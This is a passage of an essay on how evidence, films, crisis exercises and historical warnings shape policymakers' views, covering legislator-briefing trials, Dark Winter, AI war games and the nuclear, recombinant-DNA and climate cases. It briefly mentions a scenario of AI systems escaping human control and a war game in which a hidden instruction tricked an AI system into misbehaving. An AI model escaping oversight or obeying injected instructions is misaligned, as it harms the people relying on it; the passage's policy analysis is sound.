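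Banuri and colleagues suggest this is because the table has a right answer, which one partner can check once the other has seen it. The outbreak question is a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, with no right answer to check. Most of what experts dispute about a possible catastrophe is more like the outbreak question than the table, so having two officials discuss conflicting forecasts may not make either of them more accurate.

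### Briefing legislators in person

A legislator can't adopt a policy alone, as a mayor can, so experiments with legislators usually measure a smaller public step. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, worked for a veterans' caucus in a southern US state legislature. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes meeting with about 75 legislators and choosing at random which bills to brief each of them on. He then counted how many publicly added their names to a bill as cosponsors.

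The briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, in a legislature where nearly 10 per cent of members cosponsored a typical veterans' bill. That is a large effect for one conversation, but few politicians want to be seen opposing veterans, and cosponsoring takes little more commitment than signing a campaign group's statement. In *Legislating while Learning*, the dissertation that grew out of this work, Zelizer (2018) reports that information had the most influence on bills that members already leaned towards. He thinks it works mainly by reducing uncertainty, because a member who likes the sound of a bill but hasn't had time to study it learns enough to feel safe signing. If so, a briefing will have much less effect on a member who dislikes the idea to begin with.

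Who gives the briefing matters as well. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) compared two messengers on the same kind of bill in a southern legislature. One was a caucus staff member. The other was a citizen campaigner, a disabled veteran who had once interned there and still came to meetings. Both had the same information and met nearly all of their assigned legislators.

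Legislators cosponsored 16.3 per cent of the bills on which nobody had briefed them, 26.7 per cent of those on which the staffer had, and 13.5 per cent of those on which the campaigner had. By chance, the staffer had drawn some of the more popular bills, and his effect fell to about 4 percentage points once Camp and colleagues allowed for that. The campaigner had no detectable effect. Each messenger was one person who saw fewer than thirty legislators, so their personalities may partly explain the result. But the finding fits the idea that legislators discount what they hear from someone who wants a particular vote.

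Three further experiments by the same team, with professional lobbyists in a northern state, also found no effect, but they are weaker evidence. In the first two, a college's lobbyist emailed just over 200 legislators and asked them to post support for education funding on Twitter. Hardly anyone did, whether or not the email included research. In the last, the president of a trade association emailed 96 legislators and did not email another 100, and nobody in either group posted. Camp and colleagues mention another team's finding that lobbyists could win a legislator's public support by making their case to a staffer over dinner, but not by making it in the capitol.

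A briefing may also influence people who did not attend it, because legislators take cues, copying the position of a colleague whose judgement they trust. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) reports experiments showing that changing one member's mind can lead others to follow. In his dissertation, Zelizer also reports that a briefing and a cue together raised support by more than the sum of their separate effects.

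According to the Niskanen Center's account of research by the political scientist Christian Fong, legislators copy the best-informed members, and when different members become the best informed, they switch to them. Someone with time to brief only ten people might therefore do better to choose members whom others ask about technology than to pick ten at random. But legislators who copy a trusted member will also copy that member's mistakes.

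Cue-taking can also lead these experiments to underestimate the effect of a briefing, because a briefed legislator may persuade an unbriefed one in the comparison group.

### Help for Congress and emails to the states

Only one of these trials took place in the US Congress. Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to the Research-to-Policy Collaboration programme or to a comparison group that received links to public resources. In the programme, a policy associate asked each office what it was working on and what it needed to know about children and families. The associate then introduced a small team of researchers on that subject, who might write a fact sheet, help with a hearing or comment on a draft bill. Crowley's team also randomly assigned 226 researchers either to take part in the programme or to receive ordinary training in how to deal with policymakers.

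Over the next six months, the share of offices that introduced a child or family bill containing research language was about 23 per cent higher in the programme than among the others. Offices in the programme were no more likely to introduce child or family bills overall, so the programme seems to have changed how they wrote bills they would have written anyway.

Research language is a loose measure. It included calls for more research as well as references to studies and statistics, so a bill could qualify by asking an agency for a report. Crowley and Scott, two members of the team, defend the measure in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They note that federal behavioural-health bills that explicitly cited scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law. But the citations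 may not be why those bills passed, since sponsors with able staff and a serious chance of success may be more likely to include them. Crowley and Scott also helped to design the programme they were testing, which is common in this field but is a reason to want other researchers to repeat the trial.

The programme depends on many meetings, so the same group tried a cheaper version by email. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) assigned three-quarters of about 4,050 state legislators on health committees to receive research summaries from March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Over the next year, these legislators and their staff received up to 75 emails, each from a named researcher who would answer questions.

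These legislators published 24 per cent more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language. The absolute gain was small. Scott and colleagues put it at 789 posts among some 3,000 legislators over 16 months, or roughly one extra post for every four legislators. Their software searched for phrases and did not check whether a post was accurate, so a legislator could raise the count by misquoting a study. The researchers also warn that the finding may not apply outside the pandemic or to other subjects.

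In one large experiment on AI policy, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Engagement was 28 per cent higher when the emails contained expert information and 34 per cent higher when they contained a narrative. It is encouraging that offices will give a technical subject some attention, and that a narrative draws about as much of it as expert information does (films and crisis exercises make much fuller use of narrative). But engagement with an email shows awareness at most, since an aide may open a message, find it alarming or silly, and do nothing further.

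### From tax letters to catastrophes

The strongest result is still the one from Brazil, but tax reminder letters differ greatly from policies to prevent a disputed catastrophe. Several good trials had tested the letters. They cost little, the mayor could order them without anyone's approval, and within a year or so the town could see whether more people had paid. A law on advanced AI has none of these advantages. It needs a majority, it imposes costs on companies that will object, and if it works, there is no visible event to show that it did. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would have the same effect on a costlier policy, such as the preschool programmes in their first experiment. A gain of 10 points among those who attend is therefore probably too much to expect.

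Changing an official's mind is also a less clear sign of success when the risk is an AI catastrophe. It was a good sign when the Brazilian officials moved towards a study's result, because the studies were sound. But consider an official who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and meets a researcher who puts it at 10. Using a weighted average, which is rough for small probabilities but adequate here, she would move to 1.9 per cent if she gave the researcher's estimate a weight of 0.1, and to 9.1 per cent if she gave it 0.9. The right weight depends on how reliable such forecasts are, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. An official who hardly moves may be stubborn, or she may have judged the forecast correctly. An organisation that measures its briefings by how many minds they changed could therefore be counting errors as successes.

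Vivalt and Coville raise a related worry about the order in which evidence arrives. People who trust early, noisy results too much become overconfident, and in the extreme case they stop responding to better studies that come later. Vivalt and Coville had pilot projects in mind, but the problem seems worse for early warnings, where the first estimates an official hears are likely to be the least reliable she will ever get. Someone who briefs her before experts agree should tell her how much the estimates may change, and brief her again when they change.

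The findings about messengers probably carry over better, since they depend less on the quality of the evidence. An official who cannot check a forecast has more reason to ask what the person delivering it wants. A campaign group resembles the veteran, who persuaded nobody, while the legislature's own technical staff resemble the staffer who was persuasive. The comparison involved only two men in one state, so it would be worth repeating with a campaigner warning some offices about AI and a nonpartisan researcher giving others the same warning.

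Such a trial should also test capacity, which most of these experiments did not measure. The nearest example is a study of more than 400 local leaders working to prevent drug use among young people, which Crowley and Scott describe in Issues in Science and Technology. After about five years of collaboration with researchers, the leaders were twice as likely as a comparison group to name a programme with evidence behind it, and nearly three times as likely to understand how to run one properly. In a trial on AI, researchers could ask officials six months after a briefing what a particular bill would prevent and what it would miss.

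## Learning from stories and simulated crises

State legislative offices engaged with emailed narratives about as much as with expert information, but an email takes only a minute to read. Officials spend two hours watching a film and can spend two days in a crisis exercise, so either might teach them things that a research summary can't.

An official who reads in a report that the country would soon run out of vaccine after a smallpox attack can agree and turn the page. In an exercise, she might play a governor with 100,000 doses and two million frightened people, with an hour to decide whether the doses go to hospital staff or to the worst-hit county. She may discover that she doesn't know whether the decision is hers or the president's. That discovery is a gain in capacity, because she can look up the law the next morning. Her colleagues took part too, so for years afterwards any of them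 can remind the others of the problem by naming the exercise. *Rehearsing the Future*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that exercises give people practice in making judgements under time pressure that written plans cannot provide.

The official can't learn from any of this how likely an attack is. People tend to think an event more likely when they can easily picture it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and a good film makes its events easy to picture. Detail can also mislead. Suppose a story about an AI disaster has five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Each added step lowers that figure, but a well-told step makes the story more convincing. (The disaster itself may be more likely than the story, since it could come about in other ways.) The designers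 of an exercise decide in advance that the disaster will happen, so playing it gives no new evidence that the disaster would happen in reality.

### *WarGames* and computer security

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) describes what happened after President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, Reagan described the plot to his security advisers and 16 members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed the directive NSDD-145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information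 Systems Security* (White House, 1984).

The dates fit Kaplan's account, but other people were already pushing for the same change. An early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with an internal CIA routing note. According to the note, a National Security Council staffer had set up a working group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film, and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Neither the draft nor the note mentions the film, but the note describes the addition of computers as a significant change to the directive's scope. That fits Kaplan's account, since Reagan had asked about computers, but it would also fit if NSA officials had wanted the job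 of protecting computers for years and used this opportunity to get it.

Congress was hearing similar advice. *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983), testimony given that October by GAO, the congressional auditors, called for a comprehensive policy on computer security. A House subcommittee published its own recommendations in April 1984, and GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found that the directive broadly followed them.

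Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had already warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers. The film's writers consulted Ware because they worried that their plot was implausible, and he told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. Ware was also a friend of Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared the answer to Reagan's question and became the directive's main author. Kaplan says the screening brought Ware's concerns to senior policymakers for the first time, sixteen years after he wrote them down.

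The film probably explains why the president paid attention in June 1983, but it explains much less about the directive he signed, NSDD-145. The directive dealt with foreign spies, terrorists and criminals rather than curious teenagers, and it put the NSA in charge of securing civilian and business computers as well as military ones. Representative Jack Brooks objected to giving this role to an agency that the law barred from spying on Americans, and Congress passed his bill to override the directive. In Kingdon's terms, the film helped open a policy window, and the people who already had a draft wrote the policy.

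### *The Cobra Event* and the 1998 budget request

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, a scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. Michael Crowley writes in his review of *Germs*, a history of biological weapons, that a molecular biologist urged President Clinton to read the novel at a retreat in 1997, and that Clinton was soon urging others to read it. On 8 June 1998, Clinton asked Congress to add $294 million to his 1999 budget request to protect civilians against chemical and biological attacks. The money was for training and equipping rescue workers, improving disease surveillance, and starting the first civilian stockpile of antidotes and antibiotics.

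People retelling this story can easily confuse this request with the stockpile funding. The $294 million covered several departments and purposes, whereas the stockpile money Clinton signed into law on 21 October came to about $51 million, according to TIME. In a White House briefing published by The American Presidency Project, officials then proposed a further increase in bioterrorism spending, from $158 million in fiscal 1999 to $230 million in fiscal 2000.

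Clinton himself gave the novel some of the credit. In an interview in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1999), he said that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong", and that Preston's account of his sources had seemed fairly credible. It was sensible of him to ask about the sources. But sources of that kind can show at most that someone could make such a weapon, and the budget also depended on how likely anyone was to use one. (George W. Bush, who later read a history of the 1918 influenza, was at least reading about something that had happened.)

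TIME also reports that Clinton attributed his interest to real incidents from the 1990s as well as the novel. In 1995 a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and in 1996 Congress passed a law to train American cities for such attacks. The 1998 request therefore expanded work that had begun before Clinton read the novel. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) gives the novel too much credit by calling the policy an exaggerated response to a work of fiction. The novel may have made Clinton more eager, and perhaps made the request larger, but there is no way to tell how much he would have asked for without it.

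### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

On 22 and 23 June 2001, a group of mostly former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, to practise managing a smallpox attack. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* describes a scenario in which the first cases appeared in Oklahoma City during a crisis over Taiwan, and the disease reached 25 states and 15 other countries within thirteen days of game time. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The players soon ran short of vaccine. According to CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*, state and federal officials then argued over who should get it and whether the federal government could isolate whole states. Keating said the governors would not let the president turn their states into "leper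 colonies".

The organisers wanted to teach as well as plan. In *Unprepared*, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff explains that advocates of biodefence had to convince officials to take seriously an event that had never happened and whose likelihood was difficult or impossible to assess. An exercise avoided this problem because the players had to respond to the attack whether or not they thought it likely.

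Nunn told a House hearing on 23 July that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". According to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, few people heard about the exercise, and most who did were not very alarmed. The eleven weeks between Dark Winter and the attacks of 11 September are the best available evidence of the exercise's effect on its own, and it seems to have led to little beyond the hearing.

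Soon after 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney watched videotapes of Dark Winter, which simulated a smallpox epidemic, and asked for a briefing. Letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn, and by the end of November the government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine to have a dose for every American. Dark Winter did not start the stockpile, since the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, before the exercise. The attacks would probably have led to a larger stockpile anyway. The exercise may have had more influence on which danger officials prepared for than on the size of the stockpile, because nobody had attacked the United States with smallpox and smallpox vaccine does not protect against anthrax.

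Critics argue that the designers made the disease spread too easily. The designers assumed that each early patient would infect about ten others, while many estimates from past outbreaks are well below that. One patient leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection if each person infects ten others, but only 27 if each infects three. The anthropologist Ronald Barrett also objects to the exercise's use of a smallpox epidemic in Yugoslavia. He thinks it is a poor guide to how the disease would spread elsewhere, because it fell mainly on marginalised Kosovan Albanians, who already had little public health care.

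The organisers had a reason to choose a severe outbreak. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) say in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that they built the exercise to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face, and a small outbreak would have presented few of them. Some of the lessons don't depend on how fast smallpox spreads. A governor and a president who disagree about who controls the vaccine need to settle it in any case. But the number of doses a country should buy depends heavily on the speed of spread, so if an official came away with a view about the stockpile, that view partly reflected the speed the designers had assumed.

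### Exercises about AI

The best-documented AI exercise is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that grew out of work by Shahar Avin at Cambridge. Teams of players represent AI companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States. Each round covers two years. The teams choose what to research and how to treat their rivals, sometimes in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens next. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, said that attempts at a much shorter version had failed, so the time required will exclude many legislators.

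*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games between 2020 and 2024. It reports that races between the teams tended to make the world less stable, that cooperation helped to avoid catastrophe, and that unexpected crises could change the course of AI development. These are reasonable things for a policymaker to think about, but the game gives its teams conflicting objectives, so some of the rivalry comes from the rules. The designers also set AI progress faster than their own median estimates. The game may need that speed to reach transformative AI in one afternoon, but a player who doesn't know about it could leave expecting transformative AI sooner than the designers do.

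According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Intelligence Rising*, the game aims partly to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in government and business. The game can achieve that aim whether or not the risks are large. It may bring a player who thought the subject absurd closer to the truth, but it may also simply make an already worried player worry more.

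American officials have played in several other AI exercises over the past two years. RAND's "Day After AGI" series puts players on a simulated committee of the National Security Council, which must advise the president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A second *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, including senior officials. RAND runs the series mainly to find out how the government should prepare, so its reports are better evidence of what participants recommend in a crisis than of what they learned.

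Members of two House committees also played a closed-door war game on 21 July 2026 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) describes part of the premise, in which China obtains AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), the simulated attacks involved stolen credentials, interference with logistics systems, and a hidden instruction that tricked an AI system into misbehaving. Afterwards Representative Michael McCaul said that "we know China is three to five months behind us". He also said that the committee had already had extensive briefings about Mythos, so his comments can't show what the game added. The three-to-five-month figure is also an estimate, and a game that assumes China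 has caught up is unlikely to make players question it.

Exercises can also make officials more willing to use AI. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives from technology companies to the Pentagon for a game set during a crisis in 2027. Breaking Defense reports that the Army was afterwards considering whether to give AI agents more autonomy in cyber defence, especially in wartime. The exercise was meant to speed up the adoption of such agents, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Someone worried about losing control of AI might have used a similar crisis to argue for less autonomy.

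### *AI 2027* as reading for officials

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, is the best-known example of an AI story that reached a senior official. It describes, month by month, how AI systems might take over AI research and then escape human control. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the next month that he had read it. When asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it had to, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

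Readers who hoped the scenario would influence the White House disagreed about this answer. Some thought the scenario had failed, since Vance still saw AI mainly as a race with China. Others were encouraged that a vice president had discussed a pause without dismissing it. His answer shows awareness, and perhaps some thought about remedies, but the race with China is also central to the plot of *AI 2027*, so he may have taken that view from the story or already held it.

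The events in a story also need dates. *AI 2027* uses the year its authors thought the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later, and a busy reader is more likely to remember the title than the medians. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* avoids this problem by offering several scenarios, including one in which AI plateaus and never becomes generally intelligent. An official who reads them all can't mistake one for the forecast, though she still won't know how likely each is.

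No published study seems to have measured officials' beliefs before and after an AI exercise or scenario. The designers of Intelligence Rising survey players before and after the game. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues described a study of these surveys as forthcoming, but it does not appear to have been published. The study would lack a comparison group unless the designers also surveyed similar people who did not play.

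A better study would randomly give officials one of two equally vivid scenarios, one ending in catastrophe and the other in a plateau, then ask both groups how likely catastrophe is. Neither scenario would contain evidence about which ending is more likely, so if the two groups gave very different answers, the stories themselves would have changed the officials' beliefs.

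## Four early warnings and what governments did with them

Most of the experiments with officials followed them for two years at most, and a crisis exercise lasts a day or two. An early warning may take decades to prove right or wrong, and only historical cases cover that long a period. But nobody assigned the warnings in those cases at random, so there is no comparison group of similar governments that never heard them. Four of the best-documented warnings reached the US government between 1939 and 2005.

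### Nuclear weapons

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then a refugee in London, realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If some kind of atom released two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would keep growing. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and asked the British authorities to keep the patent secret, hoping they would take an interest and fund research. They kept it secret but did not fund any research.

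They had little reason to do more. Nobody in 1934 knew of an atom that behaved this way, and Szilard planned to start looking in the wrong part of the periodic table, the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Szilard was right about the chain reaction, but an official who dismissed him at the time was judging the evidence sensibly.

The evidence changed in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Within months, physicists found that each split releases two or three more neutrons. If two of those split other atoms, the number of splits doubles at every step. After about 80 steps, 2.4 × 10²⁴ atoms have split, or nearly a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, this takes about a millionth of a second.

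Physicists still doubted that anyone could build such a bomb in time for the coming war. Enrico Fermi, a leading expert on neutrons, thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Physicists soon learned that a bomb would need uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official US history (Gosling 2010), one separating machine of the kind available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to produce a gram of it.

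Fermi nevertheless briefed the US Navy in March 1939. The Navy only expressed interest and asked for further news, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Szilard, who had moved to New York, then tried to reach the president. He and another refugee physicist, Eugene Wigner, visited Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939.

Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, called a chain reaction almost certain in the near future, but a powerful bomb only "conceivable". He added that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. He also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

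Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt informally, delivered the letter on 11 October. Roosevelt worried at first about finding the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next day. The new Advisory Committee on Uranium met on 21 October and reported on 1 November. It received its first money, $6,000 for materials, in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, according to Smyth, while the budget for a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had reached several million dollars.

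Britain moved faster. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, sent the British government a memorandum on how to make a "super-bomb" from uranium-235. The government set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, to check the idea. In July 1941 it concluded that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years.

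Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, had lacked this kind of information. The National Academy of Sciences had reviewed uranium research twice that summer and told him it was worth continuing, but could not promise a bomb before 1945. He took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, and Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts American spending at $15 million in the first three years of the programme and $1.8 billion in the last three.

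Ord also writes that Lyman Briggs, who chaired the Uranium Committee, filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. It stayed there until a physicist flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. By then, the committee that Einstein's letter had created was holding up the work. But the delay may have been shorter than this story suggests, because Gosling and Smyth both report that Bush had seen a draft in the summer.

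Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that it was vital, while Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, argues that the United States would probably have built the bomb at about the same time without it. Wellerstein's case is better, because the Navy already knew about fission, Bush's research organisation would probably have taken it up in 1940 anyway, and the government committed large sums only after the British calculations. The letter made Roosevelt aware that a bomb was possible, but the MAUD report included a weight and a date, which let Bush judge a proposal.

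Einstein and Szilard were right about the physics, but their fear that Hitler would get a bomb first proved wrong. It was a reasonable fear in 1939, since Germans had discovered fission and the German army had started a secret project that spring. But German leaders decided against a large programme in 1942, and Gosling writes that German scientists were "little nearer" to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies did not learn how little progress Germany had made until late 1944. By then the American programme, the Manhattan Project, was too far advanced for its leaders to want to stop it. *Are you really in a race?* compares it with the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, which was also a response to a lead that did not exist, in that case a Soviet one.

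Szilard had tried another approach early in 1939, when he asked physicists not to publish results that might help Germany. Americans, Britons and Danes agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published the number of neutrons that fission releases. In a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised in the institute's *New report* (2015), Katja Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat. They may not have changed the outcome, since the project had so many other problems.

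Bush, Szilard and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr also foresaw that other countries would copy the bomb, and Bush told President Truman in September 1945 that a secret arms race could lead to "a very unhappy world". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why Szilard and other scientists had so little influence over the use of the bomb. Burja and Lerangis argue that only the people making such decisions can reliably affect them. Langosco accepts only a weaker claim, that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institutions involved. Bush's career supports this claim up to a point, since he understood the government well enough to start the programme but still could not get the international control he wanted afterwards.

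### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria, which copied the new DNA as they multiplied. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect a laboratory worker and spread. Others thought a weakened laboratory strain could hardly survive outside a flask, and nobody had the data to say who was right.

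The scientists doing the experiments raised the alarm themselves. After a conference in June 1973, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll wrote to the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of their colleagues. The Academy asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed his own tumour-virus experiment, to lead a committee, which met at MIT in April 1974. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* lists the committee's three recommendations: a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and an international meeting.

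In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The moratorium had no legal force, but scientists seem to have kept to it.

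About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes the meeting's two aims, reviewing the science and discussing how to deal with the hazards. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, which made agreement easier. The participants decided that most experiments could resume if scientists matched the safeguards to the estimated risk.

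The NIH turned this principle into guidelines, which it issued in June 1976 after a public hearing. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed rooms, and three levels of biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For the middle biological level, tests had to show that no more than about one cell in 100 million of a strain would keep the new DNA alive outside the laboratory. The guidelines also banned a few kinds of experiment. They applied only to NIH-funded scientists, who did most of the American work at the time.

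Politicians then wanted to go further. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy to create a national regulatory commission. Many scientists who had supported the guidelines lobbied against the bills, and new results helped them. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a cause of epidemics. Congress passed none of the bills.

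As estimates of the risk fell, the NIH relaxed its rules. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed only ordinary precautions. In 1982 the US government approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research, but that is weak evidence that the guidelines prevented one, because later work suggests the experiments would have been safe without them. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a moratorium, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. But his criticism relies on what biologists learned later. In 1974 they couldn't tell how large the risk was, and the moratorium lasted only months and mainly delayed some experiments.

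The speed of the response is probably the more useful finding. Three years passed between the conference of June 1973 and the NIH guidelines. The scientists could stop the work on their own, the government paid for most of the research, and no large industry yet depended on it. The NIH could also loosen its guidelines without asking Congress. If Kennedy's commission had existed, it would probably have taken longer to give up its powers.

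### Climate change

In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers gave him a report on pollution that included a section on carbon dioxide. A group led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle had found that about half of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel stayed in the atmosphere. Rahmstorf (2015) points out that they could not say how much warming this would cause without better models and more powerful computers. The only remedy they discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans. They did not suggest burning less fuel, so even a president who accepted all their findings could have done little except fund research.

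The White House returned to the question in 1979, when President Jimmy Carter's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences for a summary that policymakers could use. MIT meteorologist Jule Charney took a small group to Woods Hole, Massachusetts, for a few days that July. The World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019) calls their report the first comprehensive assessment of climate change due to carbon dioxide.

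Charney's group had little to work with. According to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science*, scientists had measured carbon dioxide in Hawaii for only two decades, temperature records showed no definite trend, and the models were primitive. The better models predicted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2 to 3.5°C. The group widened this range to 1.5 to 4.5°C to allow for faults in the models, with 3°C as the most likely value.

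This figure, now called climate sensitivity, lets anyone turn a forecast of carbon dioxide into a forecast of warming:

eventual warming = *S* × log₂(*C* / *C*₀)

Here *S* is the sensitivity, *C*₀ is the original concentration of carbon dioxide and *C* is the new one. If the concentration doubles, the warming equals *S*, because log₂ 2 is 1. If it rises by half, the eventual warming is about 0.58 times *S*, because log₂ 1.5 is about 0.58. That is about 0.9°C if *S* is 1.5, 1.8°C if *S* is 3 and 2.6°C if *S* is 4.5. An official in 1979 therefore knew the direction of the change and its rough size, but the high estimate was three times the low one.

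The foreword to the National Research Council's report advised policymakers against waiting for a narrower range. The oceans absorb heat slowly and would delay the visible warming, so "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". In 2021, after 42 more years of research, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. This was half as wide as the range in the earlier report, and the best estimate was still 3°C.

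The emissions forecast was less accurate. Barbat (1979), in *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2*, expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to double by about 2030 if fossil fuel emissions kept growing by 4 per cent a year. Emissions grew more slowly, and by 2025 the concentration was about 50 per cent above its pre-industrial level. A briefing that combined the two forecasts would have been about right on the physics but would have predicted the doubling too early.

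Policymakers knew about the problem but did not make it a priority. In 1980 Congress passed a law that subsidised synthetic fuels from coal, which would add to emissions, and ordered another study of carbon dioxide. That study, *Changing Climate* (1983), accepted Charney's range but advised more research rather than cuts in emissions. By then the leading experts agreed on much of the physics and disagreed mainly about how much harm the warming would do and how easily people would adapt.

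On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent sure the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Some colleagues thought he had claimed too much too soon. Newspapers across the country reported the testimony, and together with the drought it drew more attention to global warming than 23 years of reports had. Governments created the IPCC later that year, though they had begun planning it before Hansen spoke. In June 1992 they signed the United Nations climate treaty in Rio de Janeiro, and the US Senate approved it within four months.

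The treaty committed governments to avoid dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. Rich countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to the 1990 level by 2000, and the United States missed the target by a wide margin. Global emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1992.

The early warnings led governments to pay for the models, satellites and measurements that later settled much of the science, and by 1988 officials had a body of research to draw on when the public became interested. In Weiss's terms, this was conceptual use over a quarter of a century. The warnings did little to reduce emissions in that time, because cuts would have imposed immediate costs on every industry that burned fuel, and most of the benefit would have gone to people who could not yet vote.

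### Pandemics

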